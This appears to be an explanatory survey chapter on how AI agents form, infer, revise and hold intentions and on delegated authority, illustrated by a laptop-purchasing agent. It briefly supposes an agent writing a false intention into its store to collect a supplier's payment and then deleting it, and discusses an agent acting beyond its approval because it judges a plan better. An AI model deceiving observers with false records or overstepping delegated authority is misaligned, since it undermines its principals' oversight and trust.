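An order from A will leave the office with $2,000 of its budget. Suppose A's lorry will also block the loading bay all morning. The agent expects both results without intending either, just as a patient can expect a filling to hurt without having pain as a goal. The same conclusion follows from Sinhababu's definition, because the agent has no desire for a blocked bay.

An agent that intends one thing, and believes that it brings another with it, need not intend the other. This is hard to capture in a formal logic, and Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) call the difficulty the side-effect or "package deal" problem in their lecture slides. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent can choose only futures it believes possible. If it believes that every delivery from A blocks the bay, then the bay is blocked in every chosen future that includes a delivery from A. An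 agent that has the delivery as a goal therefore has the blocked bay as a goal too.

Cohen and Levesque use persistence to keep the blocked bay from becoming an intention. If the agent learns that A will send a small van, it stops choosing futures in which the bay is blocked, even though the bay has not been blocked and still could be. This shows that the blocked bay was never a persistent goal, so it was never an intention.

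This solution works only if the agent could stop believing in the connection. It can find out that A uses vans, but not that spending $46,000 out of $48,000 leaves more than $2,000. The goal of running down the budget would last exactly as long as the goal of placing the order, so it would count as intended in the logic. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* concludes that Cohen and Levesque do not solve every side-effect problem and that Rao and Georgeff's logic does, but with a weaker version of Bratman's asymmetry thesis. The full thesis holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing one will. Creel and colleagues admit that some of the problem remains in their own version.

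### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked whether someone could form an intention just because having it would bring a reward. In his example, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You do not have to drink it to get the money. A reliable brain scanner will check at midnight whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account before it is time to drink.

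By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. You will then have a reason not to drink and no reason to drink. If you realize this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Kavka concluded that a person cannot form an intention at will, however large the payment, if she has no reason to carry it out.

The laptop agent could face a version of this. Suppose D raises its price to $1,190, which makes its offer $400 worse than A's. D also promises the office $500 if the agent intends at midnight to buy from D, whatever the agent orders the next day.

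| At midnight | Next day | Compared with simply buying from A |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to buy from D | Buys from D | $100 better |
| Intends to buy from D | Buys from A | $500 better |
| Does not intend to buy from D | Buys from A | The same |

The agent would do best to intend to buy from D and then buy from A. But if it already expects to switch in the morning, it does not intend to buy from D. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent should judge the plan as a whole. Intending to buy from D and then doing so leaves the agent $100 better off than simply buying from A, so on his view it could adopt that plan and carry it out. Critics reply that by morning the $500 is already secured, so keeping to the plan would waste $400.

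Software complicates the puzzle because an agent may be able to write "buy from D" into its own store of intentions, collect the $500 and then delete the entry. D might read the store and be satisfied. But if the entry never affected the agent's planning, and the agent was always going to delete it, it would be a false record, because an entry is an intention only if the agent uses it as one.

### Inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour

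Many agents have no store of intentions, so an observer has to start from what they do. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how close an agent's behaviour comes to the best way of bringing about a given event. They model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the possible states, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

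From any state, their program computes the highest and lowest probabilities of the event under any reasonable policy. The difference between the two is the agent's *scope of agency*, or how much influence it has. The *intention quotient* shows where the agent's own policy falls in that range:

intention quotient = (agent's probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the best policy would secure laptops from A with probability 0.9, the worst policy with probability 0.1 and the agent's own policy with probability 0.7, then the scope of agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75. Over a series of states, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent has more influence.

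The researchers tried this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the car's view. If the scope of agency was at least 0.5, they took a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian, and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence that it was not. In the original collision the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, so the car could hardly have affected the outcome. They therefore varied the road surface, the view and the pedestrian's caution, and compared three driving policies.

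| Driving policy | Scenarios analysed | Scope of agency | Intention quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Undecided |
| 3 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intention |

In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) presents the measure as a way to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. It requires an accurate model of the environment and a policy that the program can analyse, which a neural network does not directly provide. It also leaves out what the agent believes, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only that it gives incomplete evidence of intention. The measure also cannot distinguish an aim from an unavoidable side effect. If the loading bay is blocked whenever A delivers and never otherwise, the two events have the same probability under every policy and therefore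 the same quotient.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a test that separates intended outcomes from foreseen side effects. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

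Suppose D cuts its price to $1,170 and the agent chooses it. D is now $800 more expensive than A, but its earlier delivery is worth $1,200. The agent would switch to A if A could also deliver on 10 June, so early delivery was an intended outcome. The blocked bay was not intended, because the agent would stay with D even if A's lorry were certain to block the bay too. When several reasons are jointly needed for an action, the test identifies the smallest set of outcomes that would have to be guaranteed together.

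In the original tie, A is as good as D even without any guarantee, so the test identifies no outcome that explains choosing D over A. It can still show that the agent ordered from D, rather than ordering nothing, in order to get laptops. This seems right, since a coin toss is not a reason to prefer D.

For systems whose beliefs and goals are unknown, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so. They apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of a level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so collecting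 the coin had not been a sufficient reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places took the coin and no longer ran to the end.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already said "banana", it stopped hinting, but when the user said "apple", it kept hinting. In another exchange, a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, and the model told him to call for emergency help. Once he added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended the user to get help. They report only single exchanges and do not say how often the model behaved in these ways.

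One example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him, because it stopped helping once he already had the knowledge. But the extra sentence may have made the model recognise the instructions as dangerous or give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a language model that an outcome has already been achieved can also change how it understands the request.

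Even if the test worked perfectly, the finance manager could not use it to find out whether her agent has settled on a supplier. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. The 2026 experiment that interrupted language models mid-reasoning comes closer, because it measured which action a model would pick at each point. But a model can pick A every time it is interrupted without making any plans around A. To find out whether her agent is planning around A, the manager would have to look at what it does next. If it writes "I will buy from A" but goes on preparing orders for both suppliers and makes no arrangements for 20 June, it has probably not settled on A.

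## How firmly to hold an intention, and when to revise it

Suppose the laptop agent has settled on A, but before anyone places an order, the office moves its deadline from 30 June to 15 June. A would now deliver five days late, so the agent should give up its plan. But an agent that gave up its plan whenever a supplier sent an e-mail would never order anything. A designer therefore has to decide which changes should make an agent drop an intention, how often the agent should check for them, and what else it must revise when it finds one.

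### Three rules for dropping an intention

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff define three "commitment strategies", each a rule for how long an agent keeps an intention.

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved what it intended |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved this, or no longer believes it possible |
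| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved this, or no longer has it as a goal |

The single-minded rule looks like this in their logic, where φ is the intended outcome:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))]

The symbol ◇ means "at some time in the future" and U means "until". "Inevitable" means in every possible course of events, and "optional" means in at least one. The blind rule is the same but without the part after ∨, and the open-minded rule has GOAL in place of the second BEL.

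A blind agent goes wrong when its plan becomes impossible. If A went out of business, the agent would keep trying to buy from it. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff write that this agent denies any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions, so it might not even accept that A had closed.

A single-minded agent would stop once it learned that A had closed. But if the office no longer needed laptops, the agent would still buy all 40, because A could still supply them. The new deadline could cause a similar mistake. If the agent had recorded its intention as "obtain 40 laptops from A", it would keep to it, because this would still be possible, and the laptops would arrive late. If it had recorded "obtain 40 laptops from A by the office's deadline", it would drop the intention once it learned of the change.

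An open-minded agent drops A in all these cases. It can only have goals it believes possible, so it gives up an impossible plan just as a single-minded agent does. However, its intentions are only as stable as its goals. If a director remarks on Monday that tablets might be better and takes it back on Tuesday, an agent that treats each remark as a new goal will cancel its request to the finance manager and then have to resubmit it.

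Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Such an agent would stop buying laptops if the office no longer wanted them, but once it had chosen A, it would not reconsider that choice while A could still deliver. If D then cut its price to $1,080, the office would miss an offer $4,000 better than A's. None of the strategies makes an agent drop an intention just because it has found something better.

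Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. They assume that agents eventually give up every intention, and a blindly committed agent gives one up only when it believes it has achieved it. If the agent's beliefs are always true, it will actually succeed. Rao and Georgeff admit that this result is of limited use, since it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intention. Singh found much the same fault in Cohen and Levesque's theory.

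### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

These rules do not determine how often an agent should check whether its intention still makes sense. Checking takes time that the agent could spend acting. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) presented a simulated robot in an unpredictable simulated world for studying this trade-off. The robot moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and its world to test whether the best way of managing the robot's reasoning depends on its surroundings.

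In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points the agent won, and varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to plan. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering it, and a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step.

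Suppose a hole is ten squares away, each move takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans again before every move, so it takes 30. If the hole closes after 20 units, only the bold agent scores. But if it closes after 5, the bold agent makes seven more moves towards a hole that is no longer there, while the cautious agent finds out one unit after the hole closes, when it next plans.

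Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time. The longer planning took, the better bold agents did relative to cautious ones.

They also tried agents that reconsidered when particular events occurred, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one appearing. These did better than agents that were simply bold. In the example above, an agent that watched its target would reach the lasting hole after 12 units, as the bold agent does, and would stop after 5 units if the hole closed. This assumes that noticing the event takes no time or computation. Rao and Georgeff make the same assumption when they propose limiting how often an agent reconsiders.

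The laptop agent can easily notice a new deadline, because the office announces it. Other changes, such as a new catalogue from D, are harder to assess. Later researchers defined an ideal agent as one that deliberates exactly when this would change its intentions. Bratman and colleagues had already concluded that no design can fully meet this standard.

An agent can instead estimate whether reconsidering is worth the cost. Suppose reconsidering costs $200 in staff time, and a worthwhile change of supplier typically saves $1,000. The agent should then reconsider if it thinks it has more than a 20% chance of changing its mind. A message headed "new prices for orders of 40 or more" may justify reconsidering, but a newsletter probably won't. Unlike a fixed policy, this rule makes the agent bolder when suppliers rarely change their prices and more cautious when they often do. The rule is only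 as good as the estimates, which the agent has to get from experience or from its designer.

### What else has to change

When an agent drops an intention, it may also have to change other plans that depended on it. Philosophers and computer scientists had studied how to revise beliefs for decades before many of them turned to intentions. Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, extended this work to agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions. In their model, an intention pairs an action with the result it is supposed to achieve. The agent assigns a value to each set of desires it might satisfy and a cost to each set of actions. It is rational if it meets five conditions:

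1. Its beliefs are consistent.
2. It believes that it can carry out every action it intends.
3. The results it intends are consistent with one another.
4. It does not already believe that any of those results is true.
5. No other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a higher benefit, meaning the value of the desires it satisfies minus the cost of its actions.

After any change, the agent must meet all five conditions again. If several sets of intentions are equally good, it chooses the one that keeps the most old intentions, and if there is still a tie, the smallest set. Grant and colleagues favor small changes because these take less effort and make the agent easier for others to predict.

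Their example is a man in Paris who wants to visit a colleague in London. He plans to take a taxi to the airport, which gets him there early enough for a good meal, and then to fly. The colleague phones and says that she will take him to a fine restaurant when he arrives. He no longer needs the airport meal, and the benefits of his options change:

| Plan | Benefit before the call | Benefit after the call |
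|---|---|---|
| Taxi, meal at the airport, flight | 1,100 − 590 = 510 | 1,100 − 590 = 510 |
| Bus, take-out food, flight | 1,035 − 540 = 495 | 1,100 − 540 = 560 |
| Bus, food at home, flight | 1,035 − 540 = 495 | 1,100 − 540 = 560 |
| Bus, no food before the flight | 1,000 − 520 = 480 | 1,060 − 520 = 540 |

He should give up the taxi and the airport meal but keep the flight. Two plans now share the highest benefit. Each contains three intentions and keeps one of his three old ones, so the rule for small changes does not break the tie either.

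In this example a new belief leads to new intentions. Someone can also tell an agent to adopt an intention. In the mildest case, the agent adopts the new intention only if it loses nothing by doing so. If the man's wife asks him to eat at home, he can agree without changing anything else, because take-out food has the same benefit. If she asks him to buy their son a present at the airport, and he did not believe he could get one there, he first has to accept that he can. Grant and colleagues treat this as trusting someone who knows more. In other cases the agent has to change its costs or its desires until the new intention becomes a rational choice.

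The finance manager could give the laptop agent similar instructions. If she had told it to switch to D when A and D were tied, it could have done so without changing anything else. If D had been charging $1,190, making its offer $400 worse, the agent could have complied only by revising something else, for instance by concluding that each day of earlier delivery was worth at least $160 to the office instead of $120.

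These postulates give an agent very little persistence. The fifth condition requires it to switch plans for any gain, however small, and its old intentions matter only in a tie. The agent would also have to keep checking that no better set of intentions exists. Grant and colleagues prove that this check is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The postulates therefore describe which intentions an agent should hold after it reconsiders, but are less helpful about when to reconsider. An agent could combine them with a bold policy by applying them only after an important event, such as a new deadline.

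### Beliefs and intentions in one database

Yoav Shoham proposed a more modest role for intentions in 2009. In *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026) explain that he treated intentions as entries in a database, so revising them means inserting, deleting or rearranging entries while keeping the database consistent. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) lists three parts: a planner, a database of beliefs and a database of intentions. The planner chooses what to do, and the databases keep track of whether its choices are still consistent with each other and with the facts.

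Shoham, Thomas Icard and Eric Pacuit developed this into a theory of how to revise beliefs and intentions jointly. In their theory, an intention is an action planned for a particular time. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. An agent that intends to order from A can assume that the order will go through and plan the delivery. It need not be certain that the preconditions will hold, but it must drop the intention if it believes that they won't.

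Later versions of the theory separate beliefs that depend on the agent's intentions from beliefs that do not. "A delivers on 20 June if we order now" does not depend on what the agent intends, but "Forty laptops will arrive on 20 June" is true only if the agent orders from A. Learning a fact that does not depend on its intentions may force the agent to drop an intention, but adopting or dropping an intention can change only the beliefs that depend on intentions. Without this restriction, an agent could make itself believe that A was cheap by deciding to buy from it.

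van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, call beliefs and intentions coherent as long as the agent could perform the intended actions with their preconditions met. It isn't enough to check each action separately, since the office could afford either A's laptops or the docking stations but not both.

The new deadline shows how such a revision works. Suppose the agent intends to order from A, to clear the storeroom on 20 June, and to spend $1,500 of the remaining $2,000 on carrying cases. It then learns that the laptops must arrive by 15 June.

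1. The agent records the new deadline. An order from A would arrive on 20 June, so A is no longer an admissible option and the agent deletes its intention to order from A.
2. It also deletes the beliefs that depended on that intention, namely that 40 laptops will arrive on 20 June and that $2,000 will be left over.
3. The goal of obtaining 40 laptops remains, so the planner goes through the quotes again. B and C would both be late, and C is still not approved. D can deliver on 10 June for $47,200, which is within the budget, so the agent adopts the intention to order from D.
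4. It now expects the laptops on 10 June and $800 left over. It moves the clearing of the storeroom to 10 June and drops the carrying cases, which the office can no longer afford.

D costs the office $1,200 more than A but delivers the laptops ten days earlier. The office never placed an order with A, so it owes A nothing, and the agent can change its mind without asking A. The agent still has to ask the finance manager to approve D, even if she has already approved A.

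Someone else may also have plans for the storeroom. Motamed and colleagues extend Shoham's approach to groups, where changing one intention can upset several others. They call intentions *weakly coherent* if everyone could carry them out by cooperating, and *strongly coherent* if each person or group could carry out its own intentions whatever the others did. For example, Alice intends to write a proof, and Bob intends to write the introduction and then discuss the finished paper with her. Bob's plan is only weakly coherent with the facts, because he cannot discuss the finished paper unless Alice writes the proof. The laptop agent's intention to order from D is also only weakly coherent until the finance manager approves it.

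A group may also have several equally good ways to restore consistency. If two purchasing agents each intend to place the order, and the office wants exactly one of them to do so, one agent has to drop its intention, but nothing determines which. Motamed and colleagues' method returns both solutions instead of picking one arbitrarily. Somebody still has to choose between them. Otherwise, both agents may place the order and the office will get 80 laptops, or both may drop it and the office will get none.

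### Whether an intention is a reason to continue

An intention helps an agent plan, but whether it also gives the agent a reason to carry it out is a separate question. Suppose D had cut its price to $1,170 before the deadline changed, making its offer $400 better than A's. If the intention to buy from A counted as a reason worth $500, the agent should have stayed with A even after comparing the two offers.

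Bratman thought intentions could not work like this. If they did, an agent could give itself a reason to do anything just by intending to do it. An agent that foolishly settled on C, which is not an approved supplier, would then have more reason to buy from C than before. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*.

Bratman replies that an intention guides an agent's further planning without adding weight to the option the agent has chosen. Whether keeping the intention is rational depends partly on whether forming it was rational, and partly on whether the agent has sensible habits of reconsideration. An agent that ignores offers less than $500 better may rationally order from A without examining D's new price, if this policy generally serves it well. An agent that foolishly chose C does not become rational by sticking to its choice.

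Oddly, then, an agent that never examines D's offer can rationally order from A, while one that examines it and finds D $400 better should switch, unless switching would cost more than that. Bratman can accept this difference because he is judging how the agents reason as well as which order they place. But a critic may still ask why an agent should follow a generally good policy when it can see that the policy gives a worse result this time. Answering seems to require a reason beyond the policy, and if the intention supplies that reason, the bootstrapping problem returns.

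Richard Holton considers a case in which reconsidering is likely to worsen the agent's judgement. A person resolves in the evening to go for a run the next morning, because she knows she will want to stay in bed. Holton calls this kind of intention a *resolution*, which a person forms to withstand desires she expects to have later. When the alarm rings, staying in bed may seem better, and if she reopens the question she will probably decide to stay there. Holton argues that she can be rational in refusing to reopen it. His account avoids bootstrapping because the resolution doesn't make running any better, but her tendency to keep her resolutions helps her do what she judged best when she was thinking clearly.

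Holton's view has limits. If the woman does reconsider and concludes that she should stay in bed, going for the run would go against her own judgement. She also has to reconsider if something important has changed, for instance if she wakes up with a fever. A purchasing agent may need similar rules if suppliers can send it persuasive messages. The office could tell it to reconsider its choice when a price, a delivery date or a requirement changes, but not when a supplier just describes its laptops more attractively.

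Niko Kolodny doubts that an agent has a reason to keep its intentions consistent as such, which Bratman takes for granted. Suppose the laptop agent intends to order from both A and D. According to Bratman, this violates a requirement of consistency. Kolodny would say that we don't need this requirement to explain the mistake. The two orders would cost $93,200, which the office cannot afford, and 40 of the laptops would be useless, so the agent already has reasons not to place both. He would also find it strange for an agent to care whether its intentions are consistent, apart from what they lead to.

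The tie between A and D makes this harder to settle. Each order has enough support on its own, so no fact about A or D shows which intention is mistaken. A defender of Kolodny can reply that once the agent intends one order, it has no reason to intend the other. Bratman's later work connects consistency to self-governance: an agent whose plans conflict has not settled where it stands, and so does not govern its own conduct. People who value governing themselves therefore have a reason to care about consistency. It is less clear that a purchasing program has such a reason. Its designer can justify a consistency check more simply, since without one the program may buy too many laptops.

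### Delayed intentions in language-model agents

An agent may have to wait before it can carry out an intention. The laptop agent cannot order from D until the finance manager replies, and it may work on other things in the meantime. Psychologists call the ability to remember an intention and act on it at the right moment *prospective memory*. It is different from remembering facts, because an agent may be able to repeat its plan when asked and still fail to act when the manager's approval arrives.

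*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether eight language models carry out tasks when they are due, using a simulated week based on a psychological test for people. At each of 80 steps, the model had to choose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decide whether any of its other tasks was due. There were 81 scored tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. For 15 tasks, the model had to check a source such as its e-mail to find out that they were due. The test also included 74 decoys and changed 11 tasks during the week.

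They scored the models by a measure called F1, which penalises both missed tasks and actions that were not due:

F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed tasks)

A model that did 60 of the 81 tasks correctly and took 20 wrong actions would score 120/161, or about 75%. The researchers compared how models performed unaided and with several kinds of help. The percentages below are averages or totals across all eight models, and the last column gives their total number of wrong actions.

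| Setup | F1 | Tasks carried over from an earlier day | Changed tasks | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 |
| To-do list kept by the model | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 |
| Reminders to check, if the model wants them | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 |
| A coordinator with three helper agents | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 273 |

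With optional reminders, the eight models averaged 65.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. The abstract mistakenly gives the average as the score of the best agent, GPT-5.4. Each model went through the week only once in each setup, so small differences may be due to chance. Much of the advantage of optional reminders comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without it, the to-do list would have the highest average, at 65.0% against 64.1% for optional reminders.

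More frequent checking had much the same drawback as excessive caution did in the Tileworld. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes helped the models catch more of the tasks that depended on the clock or a hidden source, but also led to more than twice as many wrong actions as no help. The helper agents made 1,661 checks in total, compared with 106 by the unaided models, and still did worse. Even with the half-hourly reminders, the models carried out only 15.8% of the tasks that required them to check a source other than the clock. The laptop agent would face this problem if the office posted the new deadline on a web page instead of messaging the agent.

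The results for changed tasks come closest to measuring whether a model drops an outdated plan. In the best setup, the models carried out 47.2% of these tasks correctly, which works out at 34 out of 72. A total of 72 means nine tasks per model, which matches the six that the researchers rescheduled and the three they replaced, and leaves out the two they cancelled. Carrying out a cancelled task would count as a wrong action, but the totals do not separate this from other mistakes. A model could also have failed a rescheduled task either by keeping to the old time or by forgetting the task. The experiment therefore shows that these models handled changes poorly, but not how often they persisted with a plan they should have dropped.

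Long tasks may make this worse. *ProMemAgent* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that language models trigger delayed intentions less reliably as their context grows. Several researchers have responded by storing intentions outside the model's ordinary text. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) introduces PRO-MEMORY, a system that separates noticing that an intention may be due from deciding whether to act on it. The paper reports better results than existing memory systems on delayed tasks, with fewer unnecessary interventions. This separation addresses the main difficulty in Liu and Gabriel's experiment, where setups that prompted more checking often led to more wrong actions.

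A stored intention is useless if nothing starts the agent again at the right time. In the experiment on empty promises, Tang and colleagues also tried telling the models when they would run and what they could do between messages. This nearly halved the small models' failures when they had no way of acting later, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool.

*Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) proposes a store for small language models that resembles the older BDI designs. Each entry has a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Fixed rules check triggers that depend on the clock, and a language model judges whether other events have occurred. The laptop agent might store "when the finance manager approves A, order from A" as pending. When the deadline moves to 15 June, the agent has to mark this entry as cancelled and add a new one for D. If it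 leaves the old entry pending, a late approval of A could still trigger an order for 40 laptops that will arrive on 20 June.

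## Deciding what the agent is authorised to do

Suppose the deadline is still 30 June and the laptop agent has chosen A. It intends to place an order for $46,000, but its delegation envelope only covers orders up to $10,000, so it needs the finance manager's approval. The agent and the manager both need to know what that approval allows, how long it lasts, and whether it covers anything besides this order.

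### Permission and power to bind

In 1913 the American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished several things that lawyers had been calling "rights". On his account, a person has a *privilege* to do something if she has no duty to refrain from it. She has a *power* if she can change someone's legal position by choosing to act, as an owner does when she gives away her car. Hohfeld's privilege is what we have been calling permission, and the power to bind is one of his powers. He wrote that appointing an agent involves, among other things, granting the agent such powers.

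An agent can have permission without power, or power without permission.

| Action by the laptop agent | Permission | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering eight laptops from A for $9,200 | Yes | Yes |
| Asking D for a lower price | Yes | Not needed, since the question creates no debt |
| Ordering from A after the manager has privately told it not to | No | Perhaps, if the law protects a supplier who could not have known |
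| Placing an order in the name of the firm next door | No | No |

An agent that acts without permission wrongs its principal, who may still have to pay if the agent had the power to bind it. Without that power, an agent's order normally creates no debt, so the firm next door would owe nothing if the agent ordered in its name. Neither permission nor power depends on what the ordering software will accept.

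### Raz on following an authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished authoritative instructions from advice. A friend's advice is one more reason to weigh against the others. An authoritative instruction, on his view, is also a reason to act, but it replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed, so she stops acting on her own view of how they balance. For example, when two neighbours take a dispute to an arbitrator, she considers their arguments and decides. There would be little point in asking her if each neighbour then reweighed the arguments and complied only if he agreed.

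Suppose the finance manager approves A and turns down D. If the agent treated her decision as a reason worth $1,000, it would switch to D as soon as D cut its price by $30 a machine, because that would save $1,200. On Raz's account, the agent should leave the price comparison out of its decision about what to order. It can still tell her about D's new price, since her decision doesn't prevent it from reporting what it knows.

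Adamo (2023), in *Authority, Delegation, and Plans*, accepts Raz's view and argues that all plans work this way, including those a person makes for herself. This is close to Bratman's claim that an intention closes a question. The difference is that the agent can reopen its own choice of A without asking anyone, but only the manager can reopen hers.

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff objected that an autonomous person decides for herself what to do, so she cannot also accept someone else's authority. Adamo replies that following an authority's plans can help people act on good reasons, because a plan can pass on reasons that the person following it doesn't have. Wolff's objection seems less pressing for a purchasing program, but Adamo's point about information still applies. The manager may have turned down D because of a warranty dispute that the agent has no record of.

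Still, the agent shouldn't follow every instruction blindly. Raz pointed out that a person can notice a clear mistake without redoing the reasoning behind a decision. If the manager approves 400 laptops instead of 40, the agent can see that something is wrong and ask her, without reconsidering whether supplier A was the right choice.

### Why a better plan does not widen authority

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials. Better reasoning may improve a plan, but it doesn't change the permissions of the tools that would carry it out. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, likewise treat authorisation as determining which valid plans an agent may execute.

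Suppose the manager has approved an order from A for $46,000 with delivery on 20 June. Before the agent places it, D cuts its price to $1,080 a unit. D would now cost $2,800 less than A and deliver ten days earlier. The agent still needs the manager's approval to order from D, even though she would probably give it. If the agent's authority covered any plan it judged to be better, her limit would only stop plans it thought were worse, which it had no reason to choose anyway. She has a limit because she doesn't want to rely on the agent's judgement for large sums.

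This can be expensive. If D's offer expires in an hour and the manager is on a plane, the office loses a deal worth $4,000 more to it than A's. She could have avoided this by approving "any approved supplier, for at most $46,000, delivered by 20 June". The agent could then have accepted D's new price on authority she had given, without guessing what she would say.

A principal may approve more after seeing an agent's good record, but even an excellent record doesn't widen the agent's scope until she acts on it. Zhu and Cai propose that principals widen an agent's scope only where there is evidence that its authority has firm bounds and that someone can detect its failures and recover from them. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a tested result.

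### Permits, burdens and embargoes

The Enterprise Language of Open Distributed Processing (ODP) is an international standard for describing how people and computer systems work together in an organisation. It represents permissions and duties as tokens that participants can hold and pass on. A *permit* allows its holder to do something, a *burden* obliges its holder to do it, and an *embargo* forbids it. In *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, Zoran Milosevic and Fethi Rabhi use these tokens to specify a system that matches patients with clinical trials.

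| Token | Holder | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Matching agent | Assessing whether a patient is eligible |
| Burden | Matching agent | Explaining the assessment |
| Burden | Physician | Deciding whether to enrol the patient |
| Embargo | All AI agents | Making the final decision on enrolment |
| Embargo | Everyone | Using patient data without consent |

The agent cannot enrol the patient, however good its match is. The tokens also record who gave which duty to whom, so an investigator can trace an action back to a person or organisation legally responsible for it.

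The earlier example of physicians on a rota illustrates Milosevic and Rabhi's claim that a participant can delegate an obligation but not an intent. Their formulas don't quite capture this claim. Under the obligation formula, any agent can delegate any obligation to any other, so only the embargo stops a physician from handing the enrolment decision to the matching agent. The intent formula means only that different agents' intents are not equivalent, which doesn't rule out transferring them.

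The claim about intent is harder to assess for software agents. A technician could copy "buy from A" from one agent's store of intentions to another's and delete the original, which looks very much like a transfer. Milosevic and Rabhi could reply that the second agent has an intention only once it starts to plan around the entry, and that this intention is then its own.

Their rule on consent also has a gap. It allows access to a patient's data if someone has discharged the burden of obtaining consent. As written, it would still allow access after the patient had withdrawn consent, because someone once obtained it. A rule for a working hospital would need to require that the consent is still valid.

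The clinical-trial system is a worked specification, and Milosevic and Rabhi report no measurements from it. They mention that XMPRO, an industrial software company, has adopted such tokens in its products.

### The delegation envelope and its four conditions

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that meet four conditions:

envelope = { a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

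| Condition | What it requires | For an order of eight laptops at $9,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (σ) | The action fits what the principal asked for | The office wants these laptops |
| Evidentiary (ε) | The agent relies on acceptable evidence | A's quote and the approved list are current |
| Procedural (π) | The agent uses an allowed method | The order goes through the purchasing system |
| Institutional (ι) | The agent has the authority | The order is for no more than $10,000 |

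An agent may act on its own inside the envelope. At the boundary it must ask, and outside the envelope it must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting has moved. It may act alone on domestic flights in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it must refer any international trip to a person. The envelope may also cover only part of a task, so an agent might be allowed to hold a fare but not to buy the ticket.

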